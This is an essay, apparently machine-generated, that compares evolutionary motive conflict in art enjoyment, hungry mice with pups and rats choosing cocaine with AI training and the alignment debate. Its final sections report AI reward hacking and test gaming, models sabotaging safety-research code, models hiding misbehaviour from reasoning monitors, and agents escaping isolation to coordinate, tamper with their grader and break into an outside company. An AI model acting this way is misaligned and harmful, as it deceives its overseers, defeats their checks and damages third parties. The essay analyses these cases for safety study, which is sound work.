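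The sexual display theory has been tested most directly, but the results give it little support. Men who excel may gain partners, but the studies of twins and carvers provide little evidence that artistic skill itself increases a man's number of mates or children. Women in Bignardi and colleagues' sample enjoyed music more than men did, by about five points on a scale from 20 to 100. This fits the theory slightly better, since one might expect it if women chose mates among men who performed. But women may also be more willing to report strong feelings, and the other theories could explain a difference of that size.

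Choosing among the remaining explanations is harder. Social bonding and credible signalling concern benefits to groups, or to parents and infants, so how many sexual partners musicians have does not test them. Evidence that choirs make people friendlier today would not show that music evolved for bonding, since something can be useful now without having evolved for that use. Until better evidence appears, it seems most reasonable to assume that the enjoyment of visual art is a by-product. The question is more open for music, because much of the genetic variation in enjoying it is separate from both perception and general reward. Selection could have acted on that variation if the pleasure had affected how many descendants people left.

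### Whether enjoying art costs descendants

*Attractiveness Ratings for Musicians and Non-musicians* lists ways music could have harmed ancestral people. It could attract predators or enemies, keep weak members of the group awake, and use up hours people could have spent gathering food. The paper treats these harms as a sign that music must also have brought some advantage.

Even a small reduction in reproductive success would have added up over hundreds of generations, just as a small benefit from wanting children would have. A harmful by-product can survive if removing it would also damage something useful. But healthy people with musical anhedonia suggest that musical pleasure can disappear without affecting perception or other pleasures. If the relevant genetic differences also existed in the past, selection could have removed a love of music that reduced reproductive success. Its survival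 suggests that it did almost no harm overall, or that music brought benefits that made up for the harm.

BW's case is a reason to be cautious about this argument. If people who do not enjoy music often also take less pleasure in other sounds, such as loved ones' voices, then losing a taste for music might have had disadvantages that do not appear in a laboratory.

A commenter on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a 2022 post by So8res, similarly suggests that visual taste may help people recognise healthy mates and good places to raise children. She asks how much fitness people lose when other things also appeal to that taste. Spending an hour looking at a sunset reduces fitness much less than choosing a sick partner or a barren valley. The suggestion is plausible for landscapes and faces but harder to apply to abstract painting or a fugue.

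The few available figures do not show that art reduces the number of children people have. Carvers in Papua had at least as many children as other men before adjustment for their other traits, and roughly as many afterwards. Swedish men with more musical achievement had very slightly more children, and women's musical ability had no significant relationship with how many they had. Art can take up thousands of hours without reducing births if people would otherwise have spent those hours watching television or sleeping. Listening to music takes even less time from other activities, because people can do it while they cook, work or feed a baby.

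All these figures concern people who make art. To learn whether enjoying art leads people to have fewer descendants, researchers would have to compare keen and indifferent listeners. They could do this with the Swedish twins, because Mosing and colleagues and Bignardi and colleagues drew on the same cohort, born between 1959 and 1985. Everyone who answered the questionnaire about enjoyment was at least 37, and most people have had most of their children by that age.

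## What happens when motives conflict: mice, rats and people

An animal has to choose between rival incentives when it can satisfy them only through mutually exclusive actions, according to *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, a paper on hunger in mice. Someone who plays a record while feeding a baby faces no such choice. The paper argues that motivational systems probably never work in isolation and instead compete for expression.

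Motives can compete in three ways. A bodily state such as hunger can suppress another drive, so that a starving animal becomes less fearful or less interested in its young. An animal can also want two things at once, compare them, and take whichever it values more at that moment. Finally, time and money are limited, so whatever a person spends on one motive is unavailable for another, even if they feel no conflict. For example, the simulated forager with too large a thirst penalty ate little because it spent its time drinking.

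Evidence for one kind of competition is not evidence for the others. For example, a father who works late can see less of his daughter without caring about her less.

### Hunger against thirst, fear and pain

Hunger is the best motive for studying how one motive suppresses another, because researchers can switch it on. AgRP neurons, named after a protein they release, lie in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps control functions such as hunger and body temperature. They become far more active when an animal goes without food. According to *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulating them makes an animal search for food and eat intensely, and silencing them stops it from eating. Researchers can therefore make a well-fed mouse behave as if it were hungry, without the weakness that comes with real starvation.

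Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, used these neurons to find out where hunger ranks among other drives. Hunger could suppress thirst, anxious behaviour, inborn fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mouse could get at food. A hungry mouse gains nothing by ignoring a threat unless there is something to eat, so they concluded that these choices are flexible and depend on the expected benefit as well as on the animal's internal state.

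Whether hunger overrides pain depends on the kind of pain. The Transmitter describes 2018 work by Betley and his team in which hungry mice spent less time than others licking a paw inflamed by a chemical injection. Hunger did not change how they reacted to brief pain from heat or pressure, and acute pain could suppress their appetite. Betley's explanation is that an animal cannot stay in its nest for months while an injury heals.

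### Hungry mice with pups to look after

Choosing between food and pups is a harder test of the claim about directness, since caring for one's young is a far more direct motive than eating. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit that Modulates Feeding and Parenting Behaviors* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Alcantara, Li and colleagues put female mice in a three-chamber arena for 40 minutes. One end chamber had a food dispenser and water. The other had a shelter with a pup inside, five more pups scattered around it, and loose nesting material. Mouse mothers carry stray pups back to the nest, so the researchers could count both the pups a female gathered and the pellets she took.

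They compared 13 mothers with 10 virgins that had spent two or three days getting used to pups. They tested both groups when well fed and again after 16 to 18 hours without food:

| | Virgins used to pups | Mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Well fed | Gathered pups before eating | Gathered pups before eating |
| Fasted: first act | Most ate | Most gathered pups |
| Fasted: pups gathered | Fewer than when fed | All of them, but more slowly |
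| Fasted: food eaten | About as much as with no pups there | Less than with no pups there |

The mothers were probably the hungrier group after the fast. Female mice in the same study ate about 11 kilocalories a day before mating and 42 a day soon after giving birth, and those with larger litters ate more. Most mothers still went to the pups first, although they often stopped to eat before they had gathered all the pups.

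Alcantara and colleagues also measured how each mouse divided its time, using

(time with pups − time with food) / (time with pups + time with food).

A mouse that spent 20 minutes in the pups' chamber and 10 in the food chamber would score 0.33. Scores were positive when the mice were well fed and negative when they were hungry and had no pups. When they were hungry and had pups, the scores were closer to zero, so each motive reduced the time the mice spent on the other.

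The difference between mothers and virgins does not show that mice care more for pups that carry their genes. Mothers also have different hormones, have milk and have already raised pups for a few days.

To find out whether AgRP neurons cause the shift towards food, the researchers gave these neurons a light-sensitive protein. For ten minutes before the test and throughout it, they shone light on the neurons' endings in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus crucial for parenting. With the light on, well-fed females gathered fewer pups, built poorer nests and spent more of their time near the food. The mothers ate about as much as they did after a real fast, and the virgins ate more. The light had no effect on six virgins whose neurons lacked the protein.

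In another experiment, the researchers silenced neurons in the preoptic area that had been active while seven mothers tended an earlier litter. When these mothers were hungry, they gathered fewer pups and ate more in the first ten minutes. By the end of the 40 minutes, they had eaten no more than they did without the silencing, so the treatment changed what they did first but had little effect on their appetite.

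Part of the connection runs through BRS3 neurons, which make up about 6% of the neurons in the preoptic area and which AgRP neurons inhibit directly. Virgin male mice do not usually care for pups. Of ten that received an injection of salt water, five attacked pups and one gathered them. When the researchers activated the BRS3 neurons in the same ten males, none attacked pups and five gathered them. Activating these neurons did not make hungry mice eat less, but the review *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that activating a broader set of excitatory neurons in the preoptic area does inhibit feeding, so the suppression can work in both directions.

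### When hunger turns mice against pups

In these experiments hunger made mice neglect pups, but it can also make them attack pups. Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, took food away from virgin females, which normally either ignore pups or look after them. About 60% attacked pups. The share stopped rising after about three hours without food and fell once the mice could eat again. Hunger did not make them more likely to attack prey or adult mice.

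The researchers produced the same behaviour in well-fed mice by stimulating the endings of AgRP neurons in the preoptic area. All five mice in the group attacked after 30 minutes of stimulation, but 15 minutes had no effect.

The mice do not seem to have simply mistaken the pups for food. A hungry animal's AgRP neurons quickly become less active when it detects food, but in these mice they became more active during contact with a pup.

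The mice that attacked were also no hungrier than the others, judging by how much they ate and by their levels of ghrelin, a hormone associated with hunger. But the attack rate varied with the stage of the reproductive cycle, from 32% of mice at one stage to 70% at another. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the balance between two hormones, progesterone and oestradiol. When they removed progesterone receptors from the preoptic area, 23% of the hungry mice attacked, compared with the 53% they had predicted from the animals' cycles. When they removed oestrogen receptors instead, all of the hungry mice attacked, compared with a predicted 40%. Neither change led to attacks without hunger.

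Alcantara and colleagues fasted their virgins for much longer but report no attacks by them. The virgins' earlier days with pups, the food in the arena, or both may explain the difference. The teams also describe the mechanism differently. Alcantara and colleagues found that AgRP neurons inhibit BRS3 neurons through GABA, a fast-acting chemical messenger, whereas Cao and colleagues found little sign of widespread GABA connections and attribute the aggression to a slower messenger, neuropeptide Y. Both could be right, because a connection to 6% of the cells is easy to miss in a survey of all of them.

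These attacks are the clearest case of one state changing another drive, because attacking did nothing for the mice's hunger, so they were not choosing between pups and a meal. Care can also fall without a rival motive prevailing. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* reports that male mice cared less for pups after living in groups, and that the signal responsible depended on long-term housing, not on hunger or the supply of food.

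### Pups or cocaine

A mother rat finds both pups and cocaine rewarding, and neither is a bodily need like food. Researchers can compare the two rewards using conditioned place preference. The rat repeatedly experiences pups in one compartment and cocaine in another. Later, she can move freely between the empty compartments while researchers record where she spends her time.

In *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, Mattson and colleagues (2001) used this method at different times after birth. Mothers tended to prefer the compartment they associated with pups at about eight days, and the one they associated with cocaine between about ten and sixteen days.

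*Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli* describes a 2020 study of the same choice. The rats first explored the apparatus for an hour so that the researchers could balance any liking for one side. The researchers then trained them twice a day from the fourth to the seventh day after they gave birth. The cocaine session came last each day, which left at least 12 hours for the drug to clear before the next session. As its title indicates, the study links a preference for offspring to the infralimbic cortex, an area near the front of the brain.

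Cocaine doesn't help a rat leave descendants, so Mattson and colleagues' result shows that a reward with no link to reproduction can outweigh one of the rewards most directly tied to it. The change over time is at least as informative. Pups need less from their mother as they grow, and her hormones change too, so she probably valued them less while the dose of cocaine stayed the same.

Each experiment compares a certain number of pups with a certain dose of cocaine, and a weaker dose or hungrier pups might reverse the preference. The result therefore does not show that cocaine is the stronger reward in general. An animal that compares options by value will give up some of one thing for enough of another, so its motives have no fixed ranking.

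### Is there a common currency?

Comparing pups with cocaine seems to require a measure that applies to both. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain values every option on a single scale and chooses the one with the highest value. The simulated foragers are designed to work this way.

The hypothesis predicts that exchange rates between rewards should be consistent. If a monkey finds one drop of apple juice as good as three drops of water, and one drop of water as good as two drops of tea, it should find one drop of apple juice as good as six drops of tea. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two drinks and worked out the exchange rates from their choices. Some neurons near the front of the brain fired in proportion to the value of a drink, whichever drink it was and wherever it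 appeared on the screen. Levy and Glimcher argue in *The root of all value* (2012) that activity in a nearby region of the human brain rises with the value of many kinds of reward, including food and money.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reply that an animal can choose well without calculating values. It could compare two options feature by feature, or learn directly which action to take in each situation. Neurons that seem to represent value might instead reflect something that usually accompanies it, such as how much attention an option attracts. Some choices are also hard to explain with a single scale of value. Shafir and colleagues (2002) found that honeybees and gray jays changed their preference between two options when a third was added, which should not happen if each option has its own fixed value.

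The hunger experiments provide evidence for both sides. Burnett and colleagues found that hunger often suppressed other drives only when food was within reach, as expected if mice compared the options they had. But Cao and colleagues' mice changed how they treated pups even when there was no food to compare them with. When the researchers stimulated AgRP endings in the preoptic area for an hour, the mice also ate more, but those that ate the most took longer to attack pups. If a single rise in hunger had caused both effects, the hungriest mice should have attacked soonest. Cao and colleagues conclude that the two effects depend on separate mechanisms.

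The common currency hypothesis is more informative about choices between similar goods, such as two drinks, than about how an animal decides between eating and looking after its young. A defender can explain the results by saying that hunger changes the value of everything, including pups, but that explanation would fit almost any other result too.

### What people say matters most to them

Experiments that starve parents for 17 hours and scatter their young around a room can't be done on people, so most evidence about people comes from asking them. *Family Matters* compares how people rate social motives such as staying safe, having friends, gaining status, finding a partner, keeping one, and caring for family. Ko, Pick and colleagues corrected their article in *Corrigendum* (2021).

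They first asked 3,214 adults to rank ten goals by importance. Most often, people ranked keeping a long-term partner or caring for family first, and finding a new partner was by far the most common choice for last. These people were interested in life coaching and had an average age of 47, and more than two thirds were women with a committed relationship or children, so the researchers also examined ratings from 1,560 people recruited online and 7,296 people in 27 countries, and found similar results. In the 27 countries, people rated caring for family 1.62 standard deviations higher than seeking a mate, and parents rated caring for their children 1.67 higher, which are both very large differences by the standards of psychology.

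Men, students and single people gave more weight to finding a partner than others did, but they too rated family care above it. Women rated family care 0.32 standard deviations higher than men did. The correction fixed coding errors in the data from Spain and did not change the main conclusions.

Pick and colleagues (2022) later published answers to the same kind of questionnaire from 15,915 people in 42 countries, some of whom took part during the Covid-19 pandemic. Other researchers can use the data to check how far the ranking holds across cultures and during the pandemic. The dataset isn't fully independent of Ko and colleagues' evidence, because the same research group produced both and they probably share some respondents.

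The questions were not equivalent, so the ranking may fit the order of directness less well than it first appears to. Caring for a child, which is closer to having descendants, ranked above finding a partner. But one statement was "Caring for family members is important to me", while another was "I am interested in finding a new romantic/sexual partner". A happily married woman may disagree with the second because she already has a partner, so her low score does not show that sex and love matter little to her.

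People may also rate family care highly because they know they ought to. The questionnaire left out food, comfort, curiosity and music, so it cannot show whether family care outranks the motives that the forum commenter said usually "swamp" it.

### What people do with their time

Reported hours seem harder to exaggerate than ratings, and they give a different impression. In the American Time Use Survey, people list everything they did the previous day. In recent years, those aged 15 and over have reported about five hours of leisure a day, about half of it watching television. Adults living with a child under six spend a little over two hours a day on childcare as their main activity.

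Part of this difference comes from how the survey counts. The leisure figure includes students and retired people, who have more leisure than parents do. The childcare figure leaves out time when a parent cooks or watches television while keeping an eye on a child, which adds around five hours a day for adults with a child under 13. With that time included, parents spend somewhat more time on their children than on leisure, rather than far less.

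The main problem, which better counting would not solve, is that hours depend on how long an activity takes and how soon a person has had enough of it. Suppose a mother has six free hours. The first hour with her baby is worth 100 to her, the second 40 and the third only 5, because by then the baby is fed and asleep. Successive hours of leisure are worth 20, 15, 12 and 10. Her best plan is two hours with the baby and four of leisure. If she had only two hours, she would spend both on the baby and give up leisure entirely, even though leisure gets twice as much of her time when she has six.

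Money is misleading in the same way. A family may spend forty times as much on rent as on a child's asthma medicine, and still move to a smaller flat before giving up the medicine.

Ratings fail because they show what someone thinks is important but not how much of one thing they would give up for another. Two people who both choose the top score may be willing to sacrifice very different amounts. A better measure of a motive's strength is what a person or animal does when satisfying it takes more effort or sacrifice. In one such experiment, described in Scientific American, researchers stimulated parenting neurons that connect to a reward area of the brain, and mice then worked harder to cross barriers between them and their pups.

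For people, the arrival of a child is a rough equivalent. In the American survey, employed adults with a child under six have about an hour less leisure a day than those with no children at home. This suggests that care takes time from leisure when there isn't time for both, though parents may have differed from other adults before having children. The difference is also weak evidence of how much more leisure parents would be willing to lose.

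### Motives that support each other

Motives that compete in the short term may support each other over a longer period. A nursing mouse that leaves her pups to eat turns much of that food into milk for them. In Alcantara and colleagues' study, AgRP neurons fired faster in nursing mothers than in virgins, even when both were well fed. *Hypothalamic AgRP neurons regulate the hyperphagia of lactation* also connects these neurons to the increased appetite of nursing mice. The neurons that interrupt a hungry mother's care therefore also help her feed her pups, because the food she eats supports her milk production.

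Different motives can also depend on the same neurons. Neuroscience News reports that certain neurons in the preoptic area of mice are essential both for looking after pups and for comforting distressed adult companions. Mice that spent more time with pups were also more likely to comfort other adults. If a similar link exists in people, some concern for friends and strangers may have grown out of care for children and may draw on it without reducing it. Many human activities also satisfy two motives at once. A man who coaches his son's football team may enjoy both the boy's company and the status coaching gives him among the other parents, and he cannot say how much each one motivates him.

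### Whether the more direct motive wins

Caring for pups serves reproduction more directly than eating does, but neither motive consistently won. Hungry virgins ate first, and even mothers interrupted their care to eat, while well-fed mice of both groups gathered the pups before eating.

The urgency of each need explains the mice's behaviour better. Pups left outside the nest can die of cold, while a hungry mother can eat ten minutes later with little harm. A hungry virgin has less to gain from saving another female's pups and more to gain from a meal that keeps her alive to have her own. Selection would favour mice that respond to these differences, because the number of descendants they leave depends on how much an act helps at that moment, not on how few steps separate the act from its result.

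Cocaine can outcompete pups because it acts directly on the reward system, bypassing the cues that once tended to accompany something useful. Urgency does not explain the choice, since cocaine never helps a rat and selection never favored ranking it above pups. Comfort and entertainment might compete with children in a similar but milder way if modern products have made them more rewarding than they used to be, but the surveys and time-use figures cannot test that.

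None of these studies varied how direct a motive was while keeping its urgency the same. A test in people could offer parents and other adults money to give up either an hour with a child or an hour of a favourite pastime, starting at the same amount for each and raising it until they accept. The test would take place on days when nobody is ill and nothing is overdue.

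## What the comparison can tell us about trained AI systems

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but the animals it has produced also want food, company and much else. AI training is similar in that it also selects for outcomes. Developers let a model attempt a task, grade the result, and adjust the model to make whatever earned a high grade more likely. This similarity is the basis of the evolution argument in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The argument is that selection for one outcome produced minds that want many other things, so training on one outcome may do the same, and a capable system might pursue those other things at people's expense.

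### A modest claim and a stronger one

The AI researcher Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, complained in 2022 that people conflated separate claims. His modest claim is that humans do not literally try to maximise their genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI system cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

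Soares supports the modest claim with offers that a fitness maximiser would accept. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a reasoning module that better serves the same purposes, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. They would also adjust your attractiveness so that you lose no mates. Soares would refuse, and he expects his readers to refuse without first working out how the offer would affect their number of descendants.

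One commenter disagreed, saying she knew people, mostly women, who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Another suggested testing such people by asking whether they would seriously consider making their children poorer and less happy if it led to more grandchildren. Parents who find the idea revolting care about their children's happiness as well as how many they have.

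The modest claim is well supported, but the stronger one also requires that AI training produce a similarly loose match between the score and the system's goals, and that the system be powerful enough for the difference to matter. Soares argues that two similar goals can have very different best outcomes, so a small mismatch matters more as a system gains options. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Yudkowsky use the example of sucralose. A taste for sweetness once led people to fruit and honey, which supply energy, but people with laboratories made a sweetener that satisfies the taste and supplies almost none.

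*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligence often turned species away from reproduction, there should be ruins left by clever animals that died out. But so few species have been clever enough to leave ruins that the absence of such ruins is weak evidence. Humans also became numerous before they had reliable contraception, so we can learn little from their past numbers about what happens once people can separate a proxy, such as sex, from the target outcome, reproduction.

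In a discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, one participant says that people have far more babies than they would by chance and far fewer than they could, so whether to call them "aligned" is a matter of interpretation. They would probably call an AI system misaligned if it followed its training signal only that closely. What the system does instead of its task matters more than the label. A couple who stop at two children and take up sailing do little harm, but that doesn't tell us what an AI system would do with the effort it didn't spend on its task.

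### Whether evolution had a single target

Some critics deny that natural selection had a single target that human motives could miss. Suppose a breeder lets 90% of his light moths breed but only 60% of his dark ones. If all the moths that breed have the same number of young, the light moths have 1.5 times the fitness of the dark ones. The breeder is selecting for lightness, and fitness measures how strongly he does so. Natural selection works similarly, but the trait it favours can change. Soot from English factories favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. On this view, selection favoured a desire for sex, children and the respect of others, rather than for fitness itself, and people still have those desires.

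*Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* discusses a related dispute, in which one side points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees. What selection appears to favour therefore depends on which organisms one counts.

The trait that wins can change while the score stays the same. A Go program scored on its number of wins may learn a trick that beats weak opponents, then stop using it once they learn to counter it. Similarly, dark wings and light wings each helped moths leave surviving offspring at different times.

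The critics have a stronger argument when they say that evolution was inconsistent in what it favoured. For example, making a toxin helps bacteria while their neighbours have no defence, but wastes energy once they all do. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, which is a reason to expect a closer match between motives and what was rewarded than evolution produced. A weaker form of the evolution argument still holds, because it requires only that some motives once went along with having descendants and persist where they no longer do.

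### Selecting brains and adjusting networks

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison for a different reason. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI system's abilities that breaks its alignment.) Selection can change only a brain's inborn rewards and how it learns, while a person's values form through that learning. A brain that adjusts itself twice per second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, the time selection takes to make one. When the person dies, whatever they have not passed on is lost. A developer, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that acts. Pope's earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, therefore recommends comparing AI training with how a person learns within a lifetime.

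*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* adds that modern people learn in a modern environment from birth, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to cities. A baby born in Osaka and her distant ancestor therefore correspond to two separate training runs, so the difference between them does not show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

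This is right about people but less reassuring about AI. Developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, when they release it. The model then runs in situations that its training did not include, the move from training to use that Pope says humans never made. A simulated forager that has learned to visit water can lose the habit when the food disappears, because it is still learning, but a model with fixed weights cannot unlearn an intermediate goal in that way.

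In a comment on So8res's post, James Payor replied that the usual training method is as blind as evolution, because it makes whatever small changes raise the score and has no separate set of values to adjust. He expects the result to be a cognitive mess that further training does not tidy up. As possible evidence, he notes that language models are hard to retrain to fill a gap in the middle of a text, though they learn it easily if they are trained on it from the start. Pope answered that his own objection concerned the two levels of human evolution, not its blindness.

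Both can be right. Human evolution had an extra stage at which people's wants could diverge from the target outcome. AI training lacks that stage, which gives developers direct access to the network but not to its goals.

Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in predictions about AI. He imagines a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure that teaches other car makers nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that this standard would rule out most historical comparisons. Selection and training also share at least one cause, since both keep what scored well, whatever the reason, so Pope's conclusion doesn't follow.

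### Knowing what the trainer wants

Pope also argues that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not favour inborn rewards that made people value it. He compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone rewards it for completing tasks, and it can usually explain what a request means.

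Payor replied that ancestral people did have a sense of their many descendants and their family's power, and that he values some of these things himself. The forum commenter who wrote about grandchildren made a similar point. Pope agreed that such ideas existed and said that, as his account predicts, people are more likely to value them than to value fitness itself.

The grandchildren example also shows that people can have a concept without pursuing it. Pope thinks this is because differences in fitness take so long to appear that any reward for them would rarely affect what a person learns. That problem is small for a ten-minute programming task, but it would return if developers rewarded a model for running a company well for ten years.

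In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about the evolution argument, one speaker says that developers constantly train systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is true of behaviour in situations like those in training, but it doesn't settle what produced that behaviour, or therefore what the system will do in other situations.

### One reward at the end of a task

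People start life with many primary rewards, while a system trained on a single outcome starts with one. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for capturing stones or holding territory.

AlphaGo Zero looks ahead as it plays and favours moves that lead to positions where it estimates a high chance of winning. In that sense its goal is to win, and it has no built-in preference that competes with that goal. But its designers wrote the search that turns estimates into moves, and used the reward only to train the network that guides the search. Language models usually have no such search, so any pursuit of a goal has to arise in training.

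| | Natural selection | A person's learning | Training on one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | One brain | The weights of one network |
| What counts | Surviving descendants | Food, warmth, company, novelty and other rewards | Whether the finished task passes |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | From moment to moment | Once per attempt, over a great many attempts |
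| Intermediate rewards | Selection shapes them | Many are inborn | None, unless developers add them |
| What lasts | Genes | Some knowledge, through culture | Whatever the weights retain |

The last column is an ideal case. Developers of language models usually first train them to predict text, then train them further using human ratings and automatic grades, so most models have learned from several scores.

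Even in the ideal case, the reward does not determine what the system wants. One simple training rule, called REINFORCE, changes the weights after each attempt in proportion to

*R* × Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *R* is the reward for the whole attempt, π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the probability the network gave to the action it took at step *t*, and ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The same *R* multiplies every step. If a model writes a program in 40 steps and it passes, all 40 become more likely, including any that did nothing useful.

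Over thousands of attempts, training reinforces steps that are more common in successes than in failures, probably including running the tests early. A model could therefore develop a lasting tendency to make tests pass, much as a rat comes to like a tone that precedes its meals. It may acquire an intermediate goal like this even if its developers rewarded only the final result.

The reward also cannot separate goals that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, and 20 of them have faulty tests that reject a correct program but accept a trick. On the other 980, a model that aims to write working programs and a model that aims to pass tests do the same things and earn the same reward. On the 20 faulty tasks, only the model that aims to pass tests earns the reward, so the only tasks that distinguish the two goals favour the wrong one.

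A trained system does not necessarily want reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that thinking may not have included any thought of reward. Similarly, neuroscientists know how to stimulate the brain's reward system with electrodes, but they generally don't choose to have this done to themselves.

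### Selection between a task and a rule

Evolution and reward training can also produce different behaviour from the same information. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows this with a model in which copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards the same one of these actions for every copy. Each copy that chose it produces *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

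Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations, and a share *f* of the copies choose the task. The long-run growth rate is

log *m* + 0.8 log *f* + 0.2 log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 68% if it mixes its choices in these proportions. But if every copy always chooses the task, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. With *m* = 2, a line in which 80% choose the task grows by about 21% per generation. At 95% it grows by about 5%, and at 99% it shrinks by about 21%.

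The economists explained mixed motives as a result of what individuals don't know about their own choices. Here selection favours a mixture even if every copy has accurate information about the odds, because the same random outcome applies to all the copies. If each copy faced a separate draw, always choosing the task would be best. Ordinary reward training is more like the case with separate draws, since it raises a network's average reward and no bad outcome ends the lineage.

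Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 144 situations that differed in the value of the task and the seriousness of the rule. In 60 of them, the simulated humans never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn a reward, while others used REINFORCE to learn from the rewards for their own actions. The researchers then took situations with a serious rule and raised the value of the task to twice the highest level in training:

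| Network | Broke the rule when it learned only from its latest experience | Broke the rule when it also relearned from its whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to predict which action earns a reward | 8% | 9% |
| Learned from rewards for its own actions | 83% | 69% |

The reward-trained networks had always followed this rule within the range of task values they were trained on, but their good behaviour there did not show what they would do outside that range.

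These networks had only two inputs and may have just extended a curve past their data, so it is too strong to say that they wanted to complete valuable tasks. The figures are averages over five training runs. The kind of training does not fully explain the results, since one prediction network that received an extra input marking where the rule was absolute broke the rule 43% of the time. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

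They also calculated how long good conduct lasts if later training rewards only the task. Their idealised learner chooses each action roughly in proportion to how often it has earned a reward. After 1,000 experiences in which only conduct earned a reward, it takes another 1,000 in which only the task does before half of the learner's copies break the rule. But if an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy after each of these later experiences, the evaluator will probably have seen a violation after only 37, even though most copies would still follow the rule.

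### What recent models seem to pursue

A Go program can only place stones, so it can only win by legal moves. A language model that can edit files can win without legal moves, much as contraception lets people have sex without having children. Brennan and colleagues describe experiments by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models that could not beat a chess engine by normal play sometimes edited the board instead. These models may have had the goal of winning rather than of playing the game. Or they may have taken an instruction to win too literally, which is a mistake about the task rather than a competing goal.

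MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave it documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations that didn't involve cheating on tests. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

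Sabotage of that kind earned no score in training, so a general desire for high scores probably does not explain it. The researchers also repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. More likely, the model had absorbed from human writing an idea of what someone who cheats against the rules is like, and training strengthened that whole character. Cheating with permission no longer fitted the character. If so, what the model learned from a reward depended on ideas it already had.

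A model's written reasoning can be an unreliable guide to its goals. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that when they penalised misbehaviour visible in the reasoning, strong enough training led models to hide the misbehaviour rather than stop it.

The largest case so far arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents. Each agent had its own cybersecurity task, which was to capture a "flag" from a target program, and was meant to work in an isolated environment. Brennan and colleagues report that the agents discovered they could all reach the same internal store of software packages. The agents used it as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

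The intended route to the flag was closed for between 30% and 40% of the targets, so an agent that wanted only to complete its task might have looked for another way in. But independent investigators found that much of the activity went into understanding, deceiving or tampering with the system that graded the agents. This behavior fits the goal of getting a high score better than the goal of solving the task.

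The agents may also have learned an intermediate goal. If finding out how a task is graded had often led to success in training, they might have come to do it even when it brought them no closer to a flag. We would need to know what their training had rewarded to choose between these explanations, and the investigation did not establish how they acquired the behaviour. The number of agents involved adds less evidence than it seems to, because they were sharing messages and many may have followed the others.

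The investigators also recorded agents that refused or held back, and others that helped fellow agents without benefiting themselves. Neither a desire for a high score nor a desire to capture their own flag explains that help.
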